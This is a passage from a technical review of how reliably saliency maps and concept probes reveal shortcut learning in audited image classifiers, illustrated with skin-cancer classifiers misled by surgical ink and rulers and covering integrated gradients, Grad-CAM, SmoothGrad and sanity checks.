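# The reliability of concept probes and saliency maps in audits of AI classifiers

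## What an audit asks of a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph of a mole "benign" or "melanoma", or a loan application "will repay" or "will default". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples, and nobody writes down the rules they use. Saliency maps and concept probes are tools for examining such a network after training. A saliency map gives each part of one input a score meant to show how much that part mattered to the output. A concept probe tests whether the network's internal numbers contain information about a property that people can name, such as a ruler in the picture or the sex of the patient. Auditors use both because a classifier can give right answers for the wrong reasons, and its accuracy may not reveal this.

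Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against a standard set in advance. A company's own staff can conduct an audit with access to the source code and training data, but outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. External auditors are independent, but their access to the system varies widely, and that access determines which tools they can use.

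### From image to decision

An image enters the network as a list of numbers, three per pixel for the strengths of red, green and blue. The list passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear rule (a common one replaces negative results with zero) and passes on a new list, the layer's *activation* for this input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labels.

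The usual network for medical images is the convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across the image. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write that early layers typically respond to edges and lines, later ones to textures and patterns, and the layer before the output to parts of objects. Nobody assigns these roles, and no single number in an activation has to stand for "ruler". The information may be spread across hundreds of numbers, so a probe looks for a pattern across all of them.

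The last layer produces one raw score per class, the *logit*. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. If the logits are 2 for melanoma and 0 for benign, the probability of melanoma is about 0.88. The decision depends on a threshold, which a manufacturer may set well below 0.5 because a missed melanoma does more harm than a needless biopsy. An auditor therefore has to specify whether they are examining the logit, the probability or the decision, because a ruler could raise the melanoma logit in every photograph and still change the decision only for moles whose probability was already close to the threshold.

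A *gradient* measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. For the logit $z_c$ and a single pixel value $x_i$, it is the derivative $\partial z_c / \partial x_i$. If raising the pixel value by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.03, the gradient there is about 3. The procedure that computes gradients for the weights during training can also compute them for all the pixels of an image in one backward pass through the layers. Aysel and colleagues start from the simplest case, a linear model whose class score is a weighted sum of the inputs. In that model, the gradient for each input is its weight, which is the same for every image. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of small changes. Removing a whole ruler from a photograph is a large change, so the gradient at the ruler's pixels may not predict its effect. An auditor can also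 take the gradient with respect to a layer's activation instead of the pixels, as one of the concept methods does.

### The skin-cancer classifier

Dermatologists photograph moles through a dermoscope, a lit magnifier held against the skin. The pictures often also show a ruler for scale, ink from a surgical pen, or dark corners where the instrument blocks the light. Ink may appear mostly in the training photographs of melanomas, since doctors mark the spots that worry them. It would then help predict the label, and training would favour weights that use it. Such a feature is called a *shortcut*, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not a legitimate ground for the decision. A classifier that relies on ink is in effect detecting a doctor's earlier suspicion, which is no help with a mole that no doctor has examined.

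One product already on the European market, an approved CNN, behaved this way. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports its results on 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, each photographed with and without marks in gentian violet, a purple surgical ink. Specificity, the share of benign moles the CNN correctly passed, fell from 84.1% on unmarked skin to 45.8% on marked skin, as false melanoma calls rose from 17 to 58. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas caught, rose from 22 of 23 to all 23. Because the same lesions were tested both ways, little besides the ink could explain the difference.

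Cropping the photographs to remove the ink raised specificity to 97.2%, well above the figure for bare skin, so the crop did more than undo the effect of the ink. It also removed the surrounding skin and changed the framing of the mole, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes.

Rulers caused even more errors. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars of six designs to photographs of 130 lesions, again 107 moles and 23 melanomas. They tested a market-approved CNN trained on more than 150,000 images. Its specificity was 87.9% without a scale bar. Four of the designs reduced it to between 43.9% and zero, where zero means that the CNN classified every benign mole as a melanoma. The other two caused no significant drop. A person would see all six designs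 as rulers, but the CNN's response depended heavily on the design, so an auditor who tested only one of the harmless designs would have cleared the device.

Shortcuts can also push a classifier towards "benign". About half of the benign pictures in the widely used public ISIC dataset contain colourful patches, and *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks learned to rely on them. Such a patch could cause a classifier to miss a cancer, which is worse for the patient than a false alarm. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of fairness in skin diagnosis, adds two less obvious candidates. One is the tone of the healthy skin around the mole, if clinics photographed one diagnosis more often on lighter skin. The other is the shape of the picture's dark corners, which differs between devices and so can identify the clinic.

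### What the auditor has to establish

The central question is whether the model relies on a feature it should not use. Here, "relies" means roughly that the output would change if only that feature changed. Whether the model *should* use the feature is a separate judgement that no tool can make. A ruler in an image is irrelevant to any diagnosis. A person's sex may help to diagnose one disease but be a forbidden basis for a lending decision (the law is discussed later).

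An auditor also needs to know which cases the reliance affects. Aysel and colleagues distinguish between local and global explanations. A saliency map is local because it concerns one photograph. The TCAV score, the best-known concept measure, is global because it summarises how a class logit responds to a concept over many inputs. Neither kind of explanation can easily be converted into the other. Ten saliency maps that each highlight a ruler do not show how often rulers change diagnoses, and a high TCAV score for the whole melanoma class does not identify the patient whose result was wrong.

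Finally, the auditor has to be able to show the finding to someone else, such as a manufacturer who disputes it. Verma and colleagues distinguish explainability, which makes a system's workings understandable to people, from auditability, its capacity for independent evaluation against a standard. A picture can help with explainability but do little for auditability. The skin-marking study had both kinds of evidence. Its gradient heat maps linked the blue marks to the false positives, and its paired photographs gave a count of the wrong diagnoses. The rise from 17 false positives to 58 is harder to dispute than the colours on a heat map, and anyone with the device and a pen can try to reproduce it.

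### False alarms and missed shortcuts

An audit can raise a false alarm by reporting that a model relies on a feature it does not use, or it can miss a shortcut that the model does use. A false alarm may keep a sound device out of clinics or lead its developers to try to repair a fault that does not exist. If the audit misses a shortcut, a flawed device goes into use with the auditor's approval.

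An audit's result depends heavily on the *audit set*, the labelled examples on which the auditor runs the test. This set is often not the data used to train the model, and the two can differ in ways that produce false alarms. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer network on photographs without microscope-lens artefacts, then audited it on sets in which they had added the lens to some of the melanoma pictures. The network could not have learned to rely on the lens, because the lens was absent from its training data. But a linear probe picked up the pattern in the audit set and gave the lens more importance as its correlation with melanoma there increased, to as much as 12% of the total across all the concepts and classes tested.

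An audit can also miss a shortcut because of the pictures in its test set. If they all come from one clinic with one type of ruler, or with none, the audit cannot reveal that the classifier depends on rulers. *CAMEO* makes the related point that shortcuts stay hidden when the test data resemble the training data, and appear as gaps in performance between skin tones, devices and clinics. A shortcut may even raise accuracy on data like the training data, because it predicts the label there.

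An audit can also miss a cue because the auditor did not think of it. A concept probe tests only the concepts on the auditor's list, and Rane and colleagues note that scoring concepts one at a time does not reveal when the list is inadequate. Some cues would not be on anyone's list. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes its authors' earlier finding that classifiers for Alzheimer's disease exploited the sex and race of patients in brain scans, although people could not see the underlying cues. A saliency map requires no list, but someone still has to recognise what the bright region means.

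The two errors also trade off. An auditor who flags every weak signal will miss fewer of the features a model uses but raise more false alarms. Someone who tests 100 features that the model ignores, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, should expect about five false alarms.

### Faithful, stable, and used

Whether a tool makes these errors depends largely on three properties. The first, *faithfulness*, is how closely an explanation reflects what the model computes, rather than what looks plausible to a person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a similar notion, explanation accuracy, which requires that an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". Plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness. A map that highlights the mole looks reassuring even if the ruler drove the score, and one that highlights the ruler looks damning even if the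 score would have been the same without it.

*Stability* is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. If noise too faint to see doesn't change the diagnosis but moves the saliency map's bright region from the mole to the ruler, the auditor has no firm finding to report. The same is true if a concept score depends on which fifty ruler photographs the auditor happened to collect. Stability isn't enough by itself, because a procedure that outlined the mole in every photograph, whatever the network computed, would be perfectly stable but explain nothing about the network.

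A concept is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the activations, but a decodable concept may play no part in the decision. For example, early layers respond to edges, and rulers have sharp, regular edges, so a probe on an early layer may well detect rulers in a network whose later layers discard them. Rane and colleagues observed this pattern with their lens, which the early layers encoded both in the network that used it as a shortcut and in the one trained without it. The easiest way to raise a false alarm is to report that a model uses rulers to diagnose when a probe has shown only that it encodes them.

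### What access each tool needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access that an auditor may have. With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or probabilities. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its weights and gradients. A variant called de facto white-box access lets the auditor run any computation on the model without being able to copy its weights, which may suit a manufacturer with trade secrets. Outside-the-box access covers information beyond the model itself, including training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

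| Tool | Needed from the model | Needed from the auditor | Lowest sufficient access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered-input test | Predictions, preferably probabilities | The same inputs with and without the feature | Black-box |
| Linear probe | Activations | Examples labelled for the concept | Grey-box, if it includes activations |
| Gradient-based saliency map | Gradients of a logit with respect to the input; for some methods activations too | The input to explain | De facto white-box |
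| TCAV score | Activations, and gradients of a logit with respect to them | Examples with and without the concept, and inputs of the class under study | De facto white-box |

An auditor without gradients could in principle change each pixel value slightly and query the model again, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. The audit also needs labelled examples, so somebody has to go through the photographs and record which contain a ruler. Rane and colleagues remark that biomedical researchers often have such labels for only a few hundred samples.

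The altered-input test is the most direct tool in the table and takes the least work, and researchers still rely on it. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tests general-purpose models that accept both images and text by placing four purple dots at random on synthetic pictures of light and dark skin and measuring the average change in the log-probability of "malignant". If a test this simple can expose a shortcut, why should an auditor examine the model's internals at all?

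Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on what they thought to try. An auditor who adds purple dots to an image, for example, already suspects that the dots matter. A system may also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while undesirable biases remain in its underlying reasoning, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. Some features are also hard to change in isolation. An auditor can easily add ink to a photograph, but it is much harder to change the sex of a patient in a brain scan while keeping everything else fixed. For features like that, an auditor may have little choice but to study the activations.

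*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least black-box access, because results based on outputs are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Saliency maps and probes come with no such guarantee. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, since one concerns what an auditor can be sure of and the other what an auditor might overlook. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also notes that white-box access typically excludes the training data, which is a real limit for the melanoma device. The ink experiment established that the marks changed the diagnosis, but the researchers could say only that a predominance of marked melanomas in training "may have induced" the association. Settling the cause would require examining the training photographs.

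## How gradient-based saliency maps are computed

An auditor with access to a network's gradients must choose how to turn them into a saliency map. The main methods multiply, average or filter the gradients in different ways and can produce very different maps for the same photograph.

### The gradient, alone and multiplied by the input

The plain gradient map scores each pixel by the logit's gradient there. To get one score per pixel, *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods for image classifiers, adds up the absolute gradients over the three colour channels:

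$$S(h,w)=\sum_{ch}\left|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_{ch,h,w}}\right|$$

Here $h$ and $w$ are the pixel's row and column. Taking absolute values discards the gradient's sign, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the melanoma logit.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each gradient by the value of the input itself:

$$S_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}$$

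Multiplying the gradient by the input is motivated by linear models. If a score equals $0.5x_1 + 2x_2$ and the input is $x_1 = 10$, $x_2 = 1$, the gradients are 0.5 and 2, but the first feature contributes 5 points to the score and the second only 2. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions. However, any pixel with the value zero then scores zero, whatever its gradient, and the meaning of zero depends on how the developer prepared the images. Donde (2026), in *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification*, scaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1, which makes zero a medium grey. On a scale from 0 to 1, zero is black, so the black marks on a ruler can never show up in the saliency map.

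Both methods also fail when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, equals $x$ when $x$ is below 1 and stays at 1 from there upwards. Moving from $x=0$ to $x=2$ raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat at $x=2$, so both the gradient and gradient times input are 0. A skin classifier could behave in the same way if a ruler in the image had already raised some internal feature to its maximum value. Making the ruler slightly fainter would not change the melanoma logit, but removing the ruler would lower it.

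### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed *integrated gradients* to solve this problem. The method needs a *baseline*, a reference input such as a black image. The auditor blends the baseline gradually into the photograph, computes the gradient at each blend and averages the results. Each pixel's average is then multiplied by the difference between the photograph and the baseline at that pixel:

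$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output under study, $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the baseline. The value of $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 between the baseline and the input gives a score of 1, which matches the rise in the output.

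That match holds in general. It is called *completeness*:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The scores sum to the output minus the baseline's output, because adding up a function's rates of change along a path gives its total change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this property, called completeness, gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores. Suppose the melanoma logit is 2 for a photograph and −1 for a black image. The scores then sum to 3, and if the ruler's pixels total 1.2, the method assigns 40% of the difference to the ruler. Plain gradients don't have to sum to this difference. Completeness fixes only the sum, however, so a procedure that gave all 3 points to one corner pixel would also satisfy it. Theorems discussed later limit what anyone can infer from the individual scores.

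A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the right total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the sum and adding steps if the error is too large. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammography explanations, used 64 to 512 steps with the same 5% target. The check takes little compute, and an auditor should ask to see it, but it can't show whether the baseline was sensible.

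The method has exposed real faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the network treated the word "charles" as evidence for a yes/no question. Few auditors would have suspected that shortcut. They also found a design flaw in a chemistry network after the method gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours. However, the method's inventors chose these examples, which do not show how many faults it would miss.

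### The baseline problem

In the one-input example, changing the baseline from 0 to 1 changes the score at $x=2$ to 0, because the output is 1 at both the baseline and the input, and completeness requires the score to equal the difference in output. With a baseline of −1, where the output is −1, the score is 2. All three scores are correct, but each explains the change in output from a different baseline.

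For a photograph, the auditor has to choose a baseline image to represent the absence of evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and receives a score near zero for the class, and they suggest a black image for object recognition. With a two-class classifier, no baseline can meet the second condition for both classes, because the two probabilities sum to 1. If the classifier gives the baseline a probability near 0 for melanoma, it gives a probability near 1 for "benign".

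A black baseline also hides black features. The factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero wherever the photograph is black, so the black corners of a dermoscopic picture score zero even if the classifier relies on their shape. If the photograph contains a white ruler with black marks, the marks disappear from the map under a black baseline, and the ruler's body disappears under a white one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) connects the choice of baseline to what it means for a feature to be missing, which the mathematics does not define.

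One remedy, *Expected Gradients*, averages the scores over many baselines, typically drawn from the data. *FRInGe* (2026) credits this method with less dependence on any one baseline and better stability in practice. However, the auditor is then comparing a patient's photograph with those of other patients. If many of those contain rulers in similar places, a ruler may receive a low score.

How much the baseline matters depends on where the auditor applies the method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 everyday photographs, scoring each map by how well its ranking of pixels predicted the output as pixels were added or removed. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper promotes a rival method, but the score nearly doubled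 when only the baseline changed, which is hard to dismiss. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) found much less dependence on the baseline when it integrated over a hidden layer's activations instead of pixels. Replacing the zero baseline with the dataset's average or with random noise largely preserved the ranking of images by how much a concept contributed. Those scores are for whole concepts, so they are weak evidence that a pixel map would be similarly stable.

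### SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation

Plain gradient maps often look speckled, because the gradient can vary sharply between almost identical images. *SmoothGrad* adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x z_c(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\nabla_x$ is the gradients of all the pixels together, $K$ is the number of noisy copies and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. *AGOP as Explanation* used 50 copies and a $\sigma$ of 0.15, which takes 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. SmoothGrad has no baseline and no completeness property, so it still describes how the output responds to changes near the input.

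The noise level $\sigma$ determines how near the noisy copies are to the original input. In the one-input example at $x=2$, when $\sigma$ is 0.15, almost no copies fall on the sloping part of the function, so the score stays at practically 0. When $\sigma$ is 1, about 16% of the copies fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, and the score rises to about 0.16. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for microscope slides, therefore recommends reporting both the noise level and the number of copies.

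*Guided backpropagation* changes the backward pass itself. On the way back through a ReLU, an ordinary gradient calculation blocks the signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative signal:

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = \mathbb{1}[a_i>0]\;\mathbb{1}[R_i^{\text{out}}>0]\;R_i^{\text{out}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the ReLU's input, $R_i^{\text{out}}$ is the signal arriving from the later layers, and $R_i^{\text{in}}$ is the signal passed further back. Each indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation aims to keep only paths that push the score up, which gives clean, sharp pictures, but it no longer computes the network's gradient. At $x=0$ in the example, the true gradient is 1, but guided backpropagation gives 0 because the signal arriving at the ReLU is −1. It also gives 0 at $x=2$. Its maps barely change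 when researchers randomise a network's later layers, a failure covered in the next section.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* works on the activation of a late convolutional layer, usually the last. That activation consists of many coarse grids, or feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned filter responded in each part of the image. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the logit over each grid to get one weight per filter. It then adds up the grids using those weights, replaces negative totals with zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph:

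$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

$A^k$ is the grid of filter $k$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes Grad-CAM as a generalisation of an earlier method, CAM, which required a network that averages each grid to a single number just before the output. In a network of that kind, the logit is a constant $b_c$ plus a weighted sum of the averages:

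$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient for filter $k$ is $w_k/Z$ in every cell, so $\alpha_k$ is also $w_k/Z$. The cells of the Grad-CAM map before the final ReLU therefore sum to the logit minus the constant. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) concludes that for such networks the map is a rearrangement of the class score and can't count as independent evidence about the decision.

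Grad-CAM is popular partly because its maps are smooth and highlight compact regions. The smoothness comes from enlarging a small grid. Many networks reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, so a ruler close to a mole may share a cell with it. Each cell's activation may also depend on a much wider area of the photograph. The final ReLU removes cells with evidence against the class, so a coloured patch that pushes the classifier towards "benign" won't appear on the melanoma map. To look for such evidence, the auditor would have to compute the map for "benign" as well.

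### Small changes and contributions

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) distinguishes a feature's influence relative to a baseline from the effect of an infinitesimal change in that feature. Most attribution methods measure one or the other.

| Method | What the score measures | Main choice the auditor makes | Score for $f$ at $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change | Whether to keep the sign | 0 |
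| Gradient times input | Contribution relative to zero, if the model were linear | What zero means | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Contribution relative to the baseline | Baseline | 1 with baseline 0; 0 with baseline 1 |
| SmoothGrad | Average effect of a tiny change at nearby inputs | Noise level | About 0 with $\sigma=0.15$; 0.16 with $\sigma=1$ |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither; a filtered backward signal | Layers to filter | 0 |
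| Grad-CAM | Weighted filter responses, by region | Layer | Not applicable |

Confusing the effect of a small change with a contribution can lead to either of an audit's two errors. If the gradient on a ruler is near zero, an auditor may clear the device, even though the gradient is small only because the output has levelled off. A large gradient can mislead in the opposite direction. If a classifier reacts to purple ink, the gradient may be large on bare skin because a faint tint there would raise the melanoma logit. No ink contributed to that patient's diagnosis, but a reader who treats the map as a list of contributions will look for a cause in the skin.

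Integrated gradients can mislead an auditor who uses the wrong baseline. With a black baseline, a ruler's score is its share of the difference between the classifier's outputs for the photograph and for a black image. That score doesn't predict how the output would change if the clinic took the picture without a ruler, because removing the ruler uncovers skin. The right baseline for predicting that change is the same photograph without the ruler. Only the ruler's pixels then differ, so by completeness their scores sum to exactly the change in the output. The auditor could get the same total without gradients, by running the classifier on both photographs. Integrated gradients would add only how that change is divided among the ruler's pixels.

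### How far the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compares six explanation methods on tables, text and images. Four use gradients: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The other two, LIME and SHAP, alter or hide parts of the input and observe the output, so they need no gradients. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

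The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 on 1,449 photographs classified by ResNet-18, a standard image network. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the pixels identically, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly. Too little computation is unlikely to have caused the disagreement, since the researchers used more steps and noisy copies than the methods' inventors recommend. However, ranking every pixel is a severe test, because two maps could both highlight a ruler and still order its pixels differently. When LIME and SHAP scored whole regions of the same images, their rank correlation was 0.90.

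The pattern was clearer on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants described by seven features. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs agreed poorly. This may be because the first pair measures how the output responds to small changes in each feature, while the second measures how much each feature contributes to the output.

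Newer medical studies also find that saliency maps disagree over whole regions. Donde took 40 skin photographs, half of them melanomas, and judged whether each map was on the lesion. The Grad-CAM map was off the lesion in 17 photographs, compared with 11 for RISE and 4 for Sobol', which both work by altering the input. Among the 20 melanomas, the counts were 9 for Grad-CAM, 1 for RISE and 0 for Sobol'. An auditor with only the Grad-CAM maps might report that the network relies on areas outside the lesion in nearly half the melanomas, while an auditor with only the Sobol' maps would see no such problem. One person made all the judgements by eye, so the exact counts deserve little weight, but the gap between 9 and 0 is large.

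Chapagai and colleagues scored each saliency map by how concentrated it was on the chest in X-rays. For a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, Grad-CAM's scores correlated with those of LIME and SHAP at only 0.08 to 0.22. For a convolutional network, Grad-CAM's and SHAP's scores correlated fairly well, at 0.66 to 0.79, and LIME was the outlier. Agreement between two methods on one network therefore doesn't reliably predict their agreement on another.

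Methods would still disagree somewhat even if they all measured contributions from the same baseline. *GRANITE* (2026) traces part of this disagreement to how methods treat features that act together or are correlated. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input all along the path. The Shapley method, on which SHAP is based, gives each input half because raising either one alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

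Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, since each follows from its own assumptions. That is fair for methods that measure different things. But an auditor usually has a definite question, such as whether the diagnosis would change without the ruler, and some methods fit that question better than others. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more. That could simplify a developer's work, but agreement produced by training is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

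Practitioners have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. In interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often encountered such conflicts. In a separate survey, half of the 14 participants who had encountered them at work relied on personal rules of thumb, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. When choosing between two conflicting explanations, participants often picked the one that better matched their intuition. In an audit, choosing this way favours whatever the auditor already suspects, so auditors should fix the method, baseline and noise level before anyone looks at the maps.

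## Whether maps change with the model and stay stable otherwise

Choosing the method and baseline in advance keeps auditors from picking the map that suits their suspicion, but it does not help if the method produces much the same map for every network. A map that would look the same on an untrained network carries no information about what the network learned, so it cannot be evidence that the network learned to use rulers. A saliency map therefore has to change when the model changes. It also has to stay stable when nothing relevant has changed, or the auditor may report the noise in one photograph.

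A saliency map should change when the model changes and stay stable otherwise, but a method can meet one requirement without the other. A method that drew random dots, for example, would give a different map for each network, but also for each run on the same network. Researchers have mostly tested the two requirements separately. Guided backpropagation produces stable maps, but they change too little when the model changes.

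### Randomising the weights or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known tests of whether maps change with the model. The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the maps from before and after. The *cascading* version randomises the network block by block, starting with the layer nearest the output, until no learned weights remain. Another version randomises a single layer and keeps the others. If the map barely changes, the saliency method is not responding to what the network learned.

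In the label test, the researchers shuffle the labels in the training set, so a handwritten 3 may be labelled 8. They then train a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can do this only by memorising the pictures, so it does no better than guessing on new ones. Its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans. A map that stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

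The researchers compared maps with four measures. Two are rank correlations, one on the pixels' signed scores and one on their absolute values, which ranks pixels by strength alone. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two pictures patch by patch. The fourth correlates summaries of the edge directions in the two maps. The researchers tested Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs from ImageNet, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing. They randomised Inception v3 in 17 steps.

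The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Their maps did not change, no matter how much of the network the researchers had randomized. Even for a network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation gave positive scores to most of the digit.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. In the maps for the researchers' example photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after they randomised several blocks, and the unsigned rank correlation and SSIM reflected this similarity. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Heat maps that show only the strength of each score, as many do, would discard the signs, which changed when the network did.

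### Why an untrained network can give a plausible map

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, point out that multiplying an image by two different sets of random numbers gives two pictures that look much alike. Both tend to have large values where the image does, and if the image is a handwritten digit on a zero background, every pixel outside the digit scores zero. The same holds for integrated gradients with a zero baseline. If black is zero, a white ruler will therefore tend to stand out in these maps whether or not the network uses it.

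Convolution adds outlines. Adebayo and colleagues worked through a network with one filter of 3 by 3 weights, followed by a ReLU at every position and a sum over all positions. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $l$ is the output, $w_{km}$ are the filter's weights, and $a$ is 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. On smooth skin, neighbouring ReLUs tend to be all on or all off, so the gradient hardly varies. At the edge of a ruler the on-off pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it. The outline appears even if the weights are random. The researchers also ran an ordinary edge detector, which involves no network at all, and got pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps, above all those from guided backpropagation. They cite a theoretical analysis by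 Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation seems to be partly reconstructing its input. A ruler has long, sharp edges, so its outline in a guided backpropagation map is poor evidence that the classifier relies on it.

Gupta and Arora tried to repair the methods. They compute a gradient-times-input map for every class, then compare the scores at each pixel. They set a pixel in the chosen class's map to zero if its score is positive and another class's is higher, or if its score is negative and another class's is lower. On a randomised network, every class is equally likely to keep a pixel, so they estimate that a pixel is set to zero with probability $1-1/k$, where $k$ is the number of classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes that is 99.9%, and the map went almost blank when they randomised any layer of VGG-19, a standard image network. On a properly trained network, much of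 the map remains because the logit of the predicted class is well above the others.

The repair works better for networks with many classes than for medical ones. If the only classes are "melanoma" and "benign", the same estimate implies that a random network's map keeps half its pixels. Even when a random network's map is blank, the pixels left on a working network's map may not be the right ones.

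### What a pass or a failure shows

Later critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model but dispute whether these tests measure that dependence. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which integrated gradients passed the cascading test once the researchers compared signed maps. That result fits the signed correlations Adebayo and colleagues had reported, so the failure of integrated gradients in their test came largely from how they displayed the maps.

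A more basic objection concerns the pictures. In MNIST the digit is the only thing in the image, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it. The map for an untrained network may highlight it too, simply because there is nothing else to respond to. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding. The choice of task determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researcher uses to compare the maps, so similar maps may reflect the task instead of the method. Their remedy is to average the comparison over several tasks that the same picture could belong to:

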